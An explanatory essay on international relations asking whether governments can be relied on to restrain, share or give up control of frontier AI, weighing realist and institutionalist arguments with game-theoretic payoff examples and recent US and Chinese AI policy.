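# Can states be relied on to restrain or relinquish control of frontier AI?

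## What restraining, sharing and giving up control of AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with the chips and model weights needed to build and run them. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Private companies build most of these systems, but governments have armies, police and the power to make law, and a few also have some control over the supply of advanced chips. As AI becomes useful for war, espionage and policing, it becomes a source of coercive power, meaning the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it, at home or abroad. The dispute is over whether anyone can count on governments to limit that power or hand it over.

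Companies currently have most of the money and expertise. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. His *The AI Balance of Power* also puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips that train and run models, at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. The US government's centre for testing frontier models has $10 million a year and no permanent head, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). But a government that could not build a frontier model may still be able to command the people who can. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools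 against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

### Four choices

A government can restrain itself, share the capability, relinquish it or use it.

Restraint is a state's decision not to build, deploy or use a capability that it has or could have. A country with no chips and no engineers is not restraining itself when it trains no frontier model. A possible example of restraint came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed to launch no major military operation without a human being involved. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a looser account, carried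 by Rediff in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

A government shares AI when it lets others have some of the capability while keeping its own. Trump's July 2025 order on exporting American AI set up a programme to sell other countries whole packages of US technology. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (George Mason University, 2025) reproduces the order's purpose clause, which gives two aims: stronger relationships with allies and continued American technological dominance. These aims are compatible because sharing can add to the sharer's power. A country that runs its ministries on American chips and models, for example, may come to depend on American suppliers.

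Relinquishment goes further and means destroying a capability or handing it, or the final say over it, to another body. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it for a global halt that could last decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards such a halt as the most credible way to avoid human extinction. A state that joined on those terms would no longer decide alone when to resume development. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" of control, as Mint reported in *AI national security threat*.

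Relinquishment differs from restraint mostly in that it is harder to reverse. A president can cancel a rule about human involvement in an afternoon, because the state still has the weapons and the models. A state needs time to take back a capability that another body holds, or to rebuild one it has destroyed, and other states may notice.

The last choice is to use the capability. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the US security services to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The order's stated goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

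Governments can make several of these choices at once, applying them to different people. The European Union's AI Act limits what companies may sell and deploy, but Article 2(3) exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The legislators' reasons, given in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), include the EU treaty's provision on national security and the fact that public international law already covers defence. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. This makes the exemption's reach less clear than its wording suggests.

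A rule that binds companies and exempts the army may prevent a great deal of harm, but it does not reduce the state's coercive power, and it can leave the state stronger relative to its own citizens and firms. Any count of limits on AI should therefore note which ones exempt the army.

### What a government can control

"Control of AI" covers at least five separate things, and a government may hold one of them and lack the others.

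Chips and data centres are the most tangible parts of AI, so officials can license chip sales and inspect data centres. However, a chip's location does not determine who uses it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

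Model weights are much harder to hold on to, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Once a rival has a copy, the first owner's restraint no longer keeps the capability out of use. For this reason, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision left to the companies. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing American weights, but he cites no confirmed theft of a frontier model.

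A government can also control the training of new models. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it fairly visible to other countries, but they warn that this could change. Formally, the United States does not require developers to get permission. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. By October, however, the policy analyst Adam Conner was describing a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered.

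Access concerns who may use a finished model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the episode and notes that the legal basis is unsettled, because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. The order still cut off access, although the government had not taken control of any chips or model weights.

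Finally, control includes the right to decide how AI is used. A company can supply a model and still forbid some uses, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The June memorandum to the security services responds to that possibility by directing agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system on which their personnel depend.

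### What "relied on" demands

Relying on a state's restraint means expecting it to last even when the state has a reason to abandon it. The recurring reasons are temptation, a change of leader and a rival's progress.

Money is the most obvious temptation to relax restraint. American limits on chip sales to China don't limit America's own AI development, but they show how well a security policy holds up when there is money to be made. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then. That is weak evidence of American restraint, since Bessent's explanation in November was that the Chinese had placed few orders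 for the H200.

A change of president has already undone American limits on AI twice. Joe Biden signed an order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Biden's separate memorandum on AI in national security came with a framework that prohibited certain uses. Those prohibitions lasted less than two years, until Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that opposes the change, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no such framework. The contrast is slightly less stark than EPIC suggests, because Trump's memorandum still forbids the security services to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance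 and orders a new governance policy within 90 days.

In his memorandum, Trump gives a rival's progress as a reason to loosen the rules. He argues that previous administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying AI for military and intelligence purposes. Bessent has said that competition with China will not affect the Shenzhen understanding. He may be right, but he said this one day after the meeting, before either side had a reason to regret the agreement.

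A single instance of good conduct is weak evidence that a state's restraint will last. Suppose that the restraint has a 90 percent chance of surviving any given year, independently of the other years. Its chance of surviving ten years is then about 35 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting the decade, it would need about a 99 percent chance of surviving each year. Now suppose that an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be of the 90 percent kind or the 99 percent kind. After one year of good behavior, the observer's confidence that the state is the more reliable kind should rise only from 50 to about 52 percent, because both kinds usually behave well in a given year. Ten good years would raise it to about 72 percent. In reality, some years are more informative than others. A quiet year doesn't test a state's restraint, so one year in which a rival pulls ahead may provide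 more evidence than the other nine.

### The terms of the argument

Anarchy, in international relations, is the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. The word does not imply disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and often keep the peace for decades. But when one state breaks an agreement, the wronged state has to rely on its own means or those of friendly states.

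Realism is the family of theories in which states, with no authority above them, put their security and relative power first. A realist expects a government to judge any AI agreement by how it affects that government's position against its rivals.

Institutionalism is the theory that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate under anarchy. Institutionalists agree with realists that no world government exists and that states look after themselves, but they think more cooperation is possible than realists do.

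Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. It can involve satellite photographs, on-site inspectors or instruments that report on a machine's activity. Neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would be verified, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Both schools often start from the same model, the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for more powerful AI or restrain themselves. If only one races, it gets 5 because it gains an advantage over its rival, which gets 0. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, since they bear the costs and dangers of the race and neither gets ahead. In each cell of the table, State A's payoff comes first and State B's second.

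| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A races. B has the same payoffs and also races. Each ends up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

Trusting B does not make restraint the better choice for A. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, racing gives A an expected 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, and restraint gives 3*p*. The difference is 1 + *p*, which is positive whatever A believes and grows as A becomes more confident in B. At *p* = 0.9, racing is worth 4.6 and restraint 2.7. A promise that leaves the payoffs unchanged does not help either. A fine of more than 2 points for racing would make restraint the better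 choice, because racing alone would then be worth less than 3 and racing against another racer less than 0, but under anarchy no authority can impose one.

The result of a single round depends on the order of the four payoffs, not their exact size, so a challenge to that result has to dispute the order. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry drives companies and countries to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. That fits a low payoff for mutual racing. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might make the world more stable. If she is right, mutual racing could be worth at least as much to both states as mutual restraint.

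## Why realists expect states to keep the power to coerce

The prisoner's dilemma starts from payoffs that make racing attractive, but it doesn't explain why governments would have such payoffs. Structural realists trace them to the absence of a world government, a condition that every state faces, whereas some older realists explained rivalry by a human urge to dominate. The standard statements of the structural argument are Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001).

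### From anarchy to self-help

The argument is easiest to check as a list. Lines 1 to 5 are Mearsheimer's assumptions, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder sets out in his long review *Mearsheimer's World* (2002). Lines 6 and 7 are the inferences.

1. No authority above states can enforce agreements or rescue a victim.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain what other states intend.
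4. States put survival ahead of their other goals.
5. States act rationally.
6. Each state must therefore provide for its own protection, which realists call self-help.
7. A state should therefore not surrender its means of coercion, because it may need them if another state turns hostile.

Waltz claims to need only two assumptions, that states live in anarchy and that they want to survive. In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer objects that these cannot produce rivalry on their own, because states that wanted only to survive would have no reason to fear each other. They have reason to fear only if another state might be aggressive or become so, and he thinks no leader can rule that out, because future intentions are unknowable. An American president might be fairly sure that China's present leaders do not plan to use AI against the United States,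 but not know who will govern China in 2040 or what they will want.

The weak point in the argument is the inference from self-help to keeping one's weapons, because a state that has to look after itself could still conclude that a treaty would protect it better than a weapon. Snyder raises a similar objection to Mearsheimer's inference that great powers have aggressive intentions. In Snyder's view, this follows only if states also value security very highly, more than Waltz's states do, and Mearsheimer never lists this among his assumptions.

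### Why a profitable deal can fail

Anarchy also affects how a state values a bargain. Suppose a deal on AI trade would be worth 10 to one state and 6 to its rival, and having no deal would be worth 0 to both. A merchant in the rival's position would take the 6, but a government might refuse because the other state could spend its extra 4 on cyber units or missiles.

Joseph Grieco (1988) argues in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* that institutionalists misunderstand how anarchy discourages cooperation. They worry mostly about cheating, but a state that cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains, may turn down a deal that its partner would certainly keep. Grieco writes of states that anarchy "inhibits their willingness to cooperate even when they share common interests".

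Grieco puts this in a formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *U* is the deal's value to a state, *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap. The deal is worth 6 − 4*k* to the state that gets 6, so that state accepts if *k* is below 1.5 and refuses if it is above. Grieco expects *k* to be higher when the partner is a long-term adversary and when it can easily convert its gains into power. Both conditions hold for the United States and China in frontier AI. An American official who thinks this way would judge H200 chip sales to China by how much they add to Chinese military power, however good the price.

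However, the state with the larger gain can pay the other to accept. If *k* is 2 for both, any payment between 0.4 and 3.6 leaves both better off than with no deal. If *k* is 10, the payment must be between about 1.6 and 2.4. Concern about relative gains therefore doesn't rule out a deal whose benefits the two sides can divide, but it narrows the range of divisions that both will accept. They then have to agree more closely on what each side's gains are worth, which is hard for AI because nobody knows what an extra data centre will be worth to an army in five years.

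Small gaps matter more if they compound. If two equal economies grow by 10 and 6 percent a year, the faster one has 50.9 percent of their combined output after one year and 59 percent after ten. A state that foresees such a shift in power may refuse a deal that looks harmless today.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so two states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. One builds weapons to protect itself, the other cannot be sure that they are for protection and builds its own, and the first then feels less safe than when it started.

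In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell them apart | Most dangerous: striking first pays, and every preparation looks hostile | The dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
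| States can tell them apart | Aggression may pay, but an aggressor's preparations give others warning | Safest: a peaceful state can buy defences and alarm nobody |

The earlier race between A and B shows why the advantage matters. Suppose defence becomes easier, so that racing while the other side holds back brings 2.5 instead of 5, and holding back while the other side races brings 0.5 instead of 0. The other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by holding back if B does too (3 against 2.5), but should still race if B races (1 against 0.5). Holding back is therefore A's better choice if A thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, whereas under the old payoffs A did better by racing however likely B was to hold back.

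Offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, say that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A data centre that trains a model for drug discovery can train one for targeting, and a model that finds flaws in software can help its user repair them or break in. Mearsheimer doubted that states could signal peaceful intentions by building only defensive weapons, because offensive and defensive weapons are hard to distinguish in practice. A government cannot build a general-purpose model that has only defensive uses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. In Jervis's terms, they want to move AI from the top row of the table,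 where offence and defence are indistinguishable, to the bottom row, where they can be told apart.

Whether AI favours attack or defence is less clear, and the answer probably varies by use. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could not test its plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep critical systems off networks. If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed states can fall behind in AI without losing their ability to deter an invasion. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly feared a first strike might attack a rival's AI programme to prevent one.

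Robert Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model of two states under anarchy to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. This makes it harder to predict what would happen even if AI turns out to favour the attacker.

### How much power is enough

Structural realists agree that states live in a self-help world but disagree about whether states seek enough power or as much as they can get, according to *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest.

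Waltz, a defensive realist, expects states to want enough power to be safe and "to maintain their positions in the system". A state that seeks more will usually provoke others to arm or form alliances against it, a response realists call balancing. Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, thinks no state can know how much power it will need in the future, so the safest course is to become a hegemon, the only great power in its region, and to prevent one from emerging in any other region.

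Snyder explains the difference between Waltz and Mearsheimer in terms of diminishing returns. Suppose security is the chance that a state's core interests survive the next decade, and a new military AI programme is worth its cost only if it raises that chance by more than 4 percentage points. The first programme raises it from 80 to 90 percent, the second from 90 to 95 and the third from 95 to 97.5. Waltz's state buys only two, because the third would add just 2.5 points. Mearsheimer denies that returns must fall in this way. If the third programme left no rival able to threaten the state and raised its chance to 99.5 percent, the gain would be 4.5 points and the programme would be worth buying.

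Much therefore depends on whether AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Mearsheimer's book treats global hegemony as virtually impossible unless one state can devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation, and Fearon thinks AI will not give a state that ability. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) has since extended his account of great-power competition to the next fifty years. India's World's summary, published under the same title, reports that he expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the three great powers throughout. That forecast is hard to reconcile with one of them gaining a decisive advantage through AI.

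Even offensive realists don't expect states to seek dominance regardless of the consequences. Mearsheimer said in 2006 that, as an American, he would ideally want only the United States to have nuclear weapons. But he preferred living with a nuclear-armed Iraq to fighting a preventive war, because he thought the war would be a disaster. By the same reasoning, the United States could want a monopoly of frontier AI and still judge that attacking Chinese data centres would be too damaging.

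Charles Glaser is more optimistic about cooperation than Waltz. In *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help* (1994/95), he argues that a state which cares only about its own security should sometimes choose arms control. Arms races are risky because a state can lose them, and because a rival that feels less secure may become more dangerous. A state should weigh those risks against the risk that its partner will cheat.

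Suppose that a state has a 95 percent chance of remaining safe for a decade if it wins an AI race and a 70 percent chance if it loses. Under an agreement, its chance is 92 percent if the rival complies and 75 percent if the rival cheats. Suppose also that the rival will race if this state does. With even odds of winning, racing gives the state an 82.5 percent chance of remaining safe. The agreement is then better as long as the chance of cheating is below about 56 percent, so it can be worth signing even with a rival the state largely distrusts. But if the state is 90 percent sure of winning, racing gives it a 92.5 percent chance, which is better than even an agreement that nobody breaks. Two overconfident governments could both refuse an agreement for this reason, although at least one would be wrong about its chances of winning.

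### What each version predicts

Applied to frontier AI, the three positions lead to different expectations.

| | Restraint | Sharing | Use | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive realists (Mearsheimer) | Only while getting ahead costs more than it brings | With weaker allies, to gain influence; not with a peer | To gain an advantage over rivals | A leading state passes up a cheap and safe chance to widen its lead |
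| Defensive realists (Waltz) | Once the state is secure and more power would provoke balancing | With states that face the same threat | To match rivals and protect itself | Secure states keep paying for dominance while rivals arm in response |
| Glaser | When racing is riskier than a limit that a rival might break | Even with a rival, if it improves both sides' security | When no available agreement would make the state safer | States refuse limits even when they can detect cheating and do not expect to win a race |

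The American record so far fits none of these perfectly. An offensive realist would recognise the goal of lasting advantage in Trump's June memorandum, but his administration's approval of chip sales to China looks like a poor way to reach it. An offensive realist could say that the chips keep China dependent on American suppliers, or that lobbying led the government into a mistake. The first answer is a claim about Chinese behaviour that later events could refute. The second means accepting that domestic politics can override the pressures of anarchy, and if that happens often, the theory is a poor guide to what governments will do. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations is weaker evidence, since realists of all three kinds could accept a promise that requires states to give up so little.

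A realist can explain away almost any restraint by saying that the state was waiting for a better moment. Mearsheimer's theory is compatible with this explanation, because in it great powers put off expansion when they stand to lose too much. A fair test therefore requires estimating beforehand what a state could gain by pressing on and what it would risk. If a government could have widened its lead at low risk and chose not to, that should count against the theory, even if realists later say the government was waiting for a better moment.

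Mearsheimer told interviewers that they would deal his theory "a mortal blow" if they could show that states can communicate their intentions to each other. They offered Mikhail Gorbachev's military cuts at the end of the Cold War as an example. Mearsheimer answered that the Soviet Union had collapsed, and that this loss of capabilities explained the West's relief better than any signal did. The case is hard to settle because the reassurance and the loss of power came so close together. A stronger test would be whether a state could convince its rivals of its peaceful intentions while its AI capabilities were still growing.

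### The argument over "AGI realism"

In AI policy, "realism" often means something narrower. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used "AGI realism" in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) for the position that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in January 2025, that chip export controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models, and that this temporary lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

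Critics consider this a misuse of realist theory because AGI realists adopt its fear of rivals but drop its expectation that rivals will balance against a state that seeks dominance. If China's leaders believe that Washington is trying to dominate them through AI, a realist should expect them to spend more on chips, steal more secrets and look for allies. Mearsheimer used this argument against the invasion of Iraq, which he expected to make Iran and North Korea redouble their efforts to get nuclear weapons, and he says that they did.

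The critics also doubt that a technological lead would give Washington the control that AGI realists hope for. The United States failed to defeat the Taliban despite its overwhelming superiority, and it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, when it had no peer. The hope that democracies will use their lead to set the rules for everyone has more in common with what Mearsheimer calls "liberal hegemony" than with realism. He uses the term for the American effort after the Cold War to spread democracy and build international institutions, and he thinks policies from that period helped bring back great-power rivalry.

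The best realist reply is that rivals may not have time to balance against the leader in AI. Balancing works because rivals can usually catch up or combine before the leader becomes unbeatable, but they may be too late if AI speeds up its own development enough. Even a defensive realist would then have reason to race, since falling behind once could mean staying behind. Afghanistan is also a poor guide to this danger, because the United States fought a limited war there and chose to leave. Snyder adds that discussions of the security dilemma often omit the option of inaction, which a rival may exploit, leaving the state far worse off than if it had acted. If the United States held back, China would not necessarily do the same.

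This is a good argument against falling far behind but a weaker one for seeking dominance, which would require AI progress to be too fast for other states to balance against in time and powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. If the lead is only a few months and a rival can copy or steal the technology, the leader would provoke other states without gaining lasting safety. If the lead would be permanent, the rival has the same reason to race and perhaps a reason to attack first, so even a realist who accepts the reply might look for a mutual limit.

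### What realists leave open

Most realists don't claim that states never give up coercive power. "No realist would argue that cooperation among states is impossible", Mearsheimer said in 2006, and he added that even adversaries can cooperate, citing the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Grieco says that anarchy inhibits cooperation, which still allows for some. A state can also give up a weapon without losing power relative to its rival if the rival gives up as much or the weapon was of little use.

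Structural realism also leaves out parts of the dispute about AI. Mearsheimer admits that the theory has no place for non-state actors such as al-Qaeda, and it has none for AI companies either. It explains little about a government's use of AI on its own citizens, over whom the state already claims a monopoly of force. It is also compatible with rivals cooperating to keep dangerous technology from third parties. Fearon thinks AGI's main threat to national security may come from individuals and groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons. When asked about terrorists and nuclear weapons, Mearsheimer said that Washington must work with other states, including Syria, to keep terrorists from getting them.

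The theory could also become obsolete. Waltz accepts in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed. A body that could reliably enforce an AI agreement against the United States and China would remove the first assumption on the list. But a great power would have to give that body the means of enforcement before the body could protect it, and realists are most confident that a great power would refuse to take that step. Their theory allows for a mutual pause that each side could leave if the other cheated. They would not expect a great power to join Barnett and Scher's decades-long halt unless it kept a practical way to leave and rebuild.

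## Why institutionalists expect rivals to keep some agreements

Washington and Moscow signed several arms control agreements during the Cold War, but realists doubt that these made either government do much that it would not have done anyway. Realists and institutionalists debated the question in the journal *International Security*. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, defined institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and concluded that they have "minimal influence on state behavior". He argued that the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves, and that the rules mostly reflect the distribution of power. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that rules can change what a self-interested state finds worth doing.

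### What each side concedes

Like realists, Keohane and Martin assume that states are self-interested and have no authority above them. They expect cooperation only where states share significant interests, and they grant that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict completely.

Mearsheimer concedes that rivals can strike deals if the terms roughly reflect their relative power and satisfy their concerns about cheating. Both sides agree that they need more evidence to reach a final verdict on institutionalism.

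They still disagree about whether institutions cause states to cooperate. Mearsheimer asks for cases in which fear of cheating would have prevented cooperation without an institution, and he finds hardly any. He points to the International Energy Agency, a group of Western oil importers, which by Keohane's own account failed in the oil crisis of 1979. Keohane and Martin reply that they never claimed every institution was strong. They also ask why rational governments would spend money and reputation on NATO and the European Union if these made no difference. Mearsheimer wrote in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat, but by 1995 it was expanding. That counts against his forecast, although an alliance can survive without changing what its members do.

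On relative gains, Keohane and Martin rely on Duncan Snidal, who found that such gains matter little when absolute gains are large or more than two states are involved. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, because Snidal accepted that relative gains have important consequences when there are only two actors.

### When repeated dealings make restraint pay

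The prisoner's dilemma between states A and B had a single round. Suppose they now face the same choice every year, and each holds back until the other races, after which it races forever. The payoffs are *T* (for temptation) = 5 from racing alone, *R* = 3 from mutual restraint and *P* = 1 from mutual racing. Let *w* be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, given its impatience and the chance that the relationship will continue. A government that values a guaranteed payoff next year at 95 percent of the same payoff this year, and sees a 90 percent chance that the relationship will continue, has a *w* of about 0.86.

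Holding back every year is worth *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). Racing now brings *T* once and *P* in every later year, or *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If a government gets 5 for cheating while its rival cooperates, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, it will keep an agreement only if the weight it places on the next round's payoff is at least 0.5. If the payoff for cheating a cooperating rival rises to 50, the weight must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. A government with a weight of 0.9 would keep the first agreement but break the second, even though the punishment is the same.

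Repetition also makes trust useful, which it was not in a single round. At a weight of 0.9, these are the total values of holding back conditionally and of always racing, with A's total first:

| | B holds back unless A races | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back unless B races | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| A always races | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

A loses only 1 if it tries restraint and B races, and it gains 16 if B reciprocates. It should therefore try restraint if it sees even a 6 percent chance that B will do the same. But if each is certain that the other will race, both will race and confirm the other's expectation. Repetition has turned the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it trusts the other to do so. States may therefore not choose restraint even when the formula shows that it can last.

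Mearsheimer objects that institutionalists wrote payoffs like these as if states cared only about their own gains. Grieco's formula for relative gains can correct for this. If a state adds its advantage over its rival to its own payoff, racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, and the weight it must place on future payoffs for restraint to hold rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. Rivalry makes restraint harder to sustain but not impossible, at least while a state that cheats still faces the consequences.

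### A prize that ends the game

The institutionalist result depends on states being able to retaliate in the next round after losing one, as governments can in trade. But Mearsheimer argues that a state that lets its rival get ahead militarily may be destroyed before it can retaliate.

Suppose that racing alone has a probability *q* of producing a decisive strategic advantage, after which the winner collects 5 every year and the loser can do nothing about it. If the attempt fails, both race and get 1 a year. The weight on the future must now be at least 0.5/(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 if a decisive win is impossible, 0.67 if its probability is 25 percent and 0.83 if it is 40 percent. At 50 percent the required weight is 1, which no government reaches if it has any preference for getting things sooner. More patience doesn't help at that point, because a government that gives more weight to the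 lasting losses from a failed attempt also gives more weight to the lasting gains from a successful one.

The *q* that matters here is the government's own estimate. Fearon argues that AI will not let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which implies a low *q*. Two governments that agreed with him could sustain agreements that two governments with higher estimates could not.

A known end date would also undermine cooperation. If both governments were sure that the race would be over in 2030, neither could later punish cheating in that final year, so both would cheat. Neither would then have a reason to comply in 2029, because compliance would not be rewarded in 2030, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Uncertainty about when or whether AI will produce a winner helps cooperation in this respect, although it may also frighten governments.

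### What rules add

Two states could in principle follow the conditional strategy without a treaty. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), the main statement of institutionalist theory, starts from realist assumptions about self-interest and examines what rules would add.

Rules define what counts as a violation, and a threat to retaliate deters little if the two sides disagree about what would trigger it. Under the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military operations, a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets chosen by a model is arguably involved. Unless the two governments settle such cases beforehand, one may think it has complied while the other prepares to retaliate.

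Rules also help states gather information, which is why Keohane and Martin think their theory applies to security as well as trade. Realists expect a government to plan for the worst when it cannot see what its rival is doing. A government that can see more has less need to do so, and it may learn of cheating early enough to protect itself. If detection is slow, the cheater can benefit several times before the punishment starts.

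States can also link issues, so that a state that cheats on one agreement loses out on other issues too. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain made concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy, and in return its partners kept their sanctions on Argentina. Mearsheimer argues that Britain could have struck such bargains without the Community. Keohane and Martin think he underrates how hard that would have been, because outside the Community only Commonwealth countries and the United States gave Britain significant support, and American support came later.

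Suppose that A and B also have a trade deal worth 1 a year to each, which ends if either cheats on AI. Under the formula, this linkage lowers the weight needed for restraint from 0.5 to 0.4. With a temptation of 50, however, the weight falls only from 0.96 to 0.94. To lower it to 0.8, the trade deal would have to be worth nearly 10 a year, more than three times the value of restraint itself. Linkage can support a modest AI agreement, but a very large prize would outweigh most of the bargains two rivals could offer each other.

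Finally, existing rules make the next agreement easier to reach. Once officials have agreed on definitions, a meeting schedule and a way to handle complaints, they can add a new limit without negotiating those again. Regular meetings also let the two sides divide a large bargain into smaller ones, so neither has to risk everything on a single promise.

Keohane and Martin stress that states face problems of coordination as well as cheating. Several agreements may suit both sides, but each side prefers a different one. Two governments might both want a common test for dangerous models, but each might favour the test that its own companies already pass. An institution can help by making one option the obvious choice. By disclosing figures such as military spending, it can also reassure members about how the gains are divided, which partly answers Grieco's objection.

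### Self-binding and taboos

A powerful state may have another reason to accept rules. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argues that states that win major wars can make their power last longer by limiting how they use it. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, but they have less reason to resist if it commits itself to institutions that give them a say.

Suppose a leading state could gain 8 units of benefit a year by acting as it liked, but after ten years other states would combine against it and hold it to 3. Over thirty years it would gain 140. If it accepted rules that gave it 6 a year, and the other states went along with them throughout, it would gain 180. Restraint is better for the state because its lead is temporary. A government that expected its lead to last all thirty years would expect to gain 240 by acting as it liked, and would not have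 this reason to bind itself. Forecasts of a permanent American lead in AI therefore weaken the case for the United States to bind itself.

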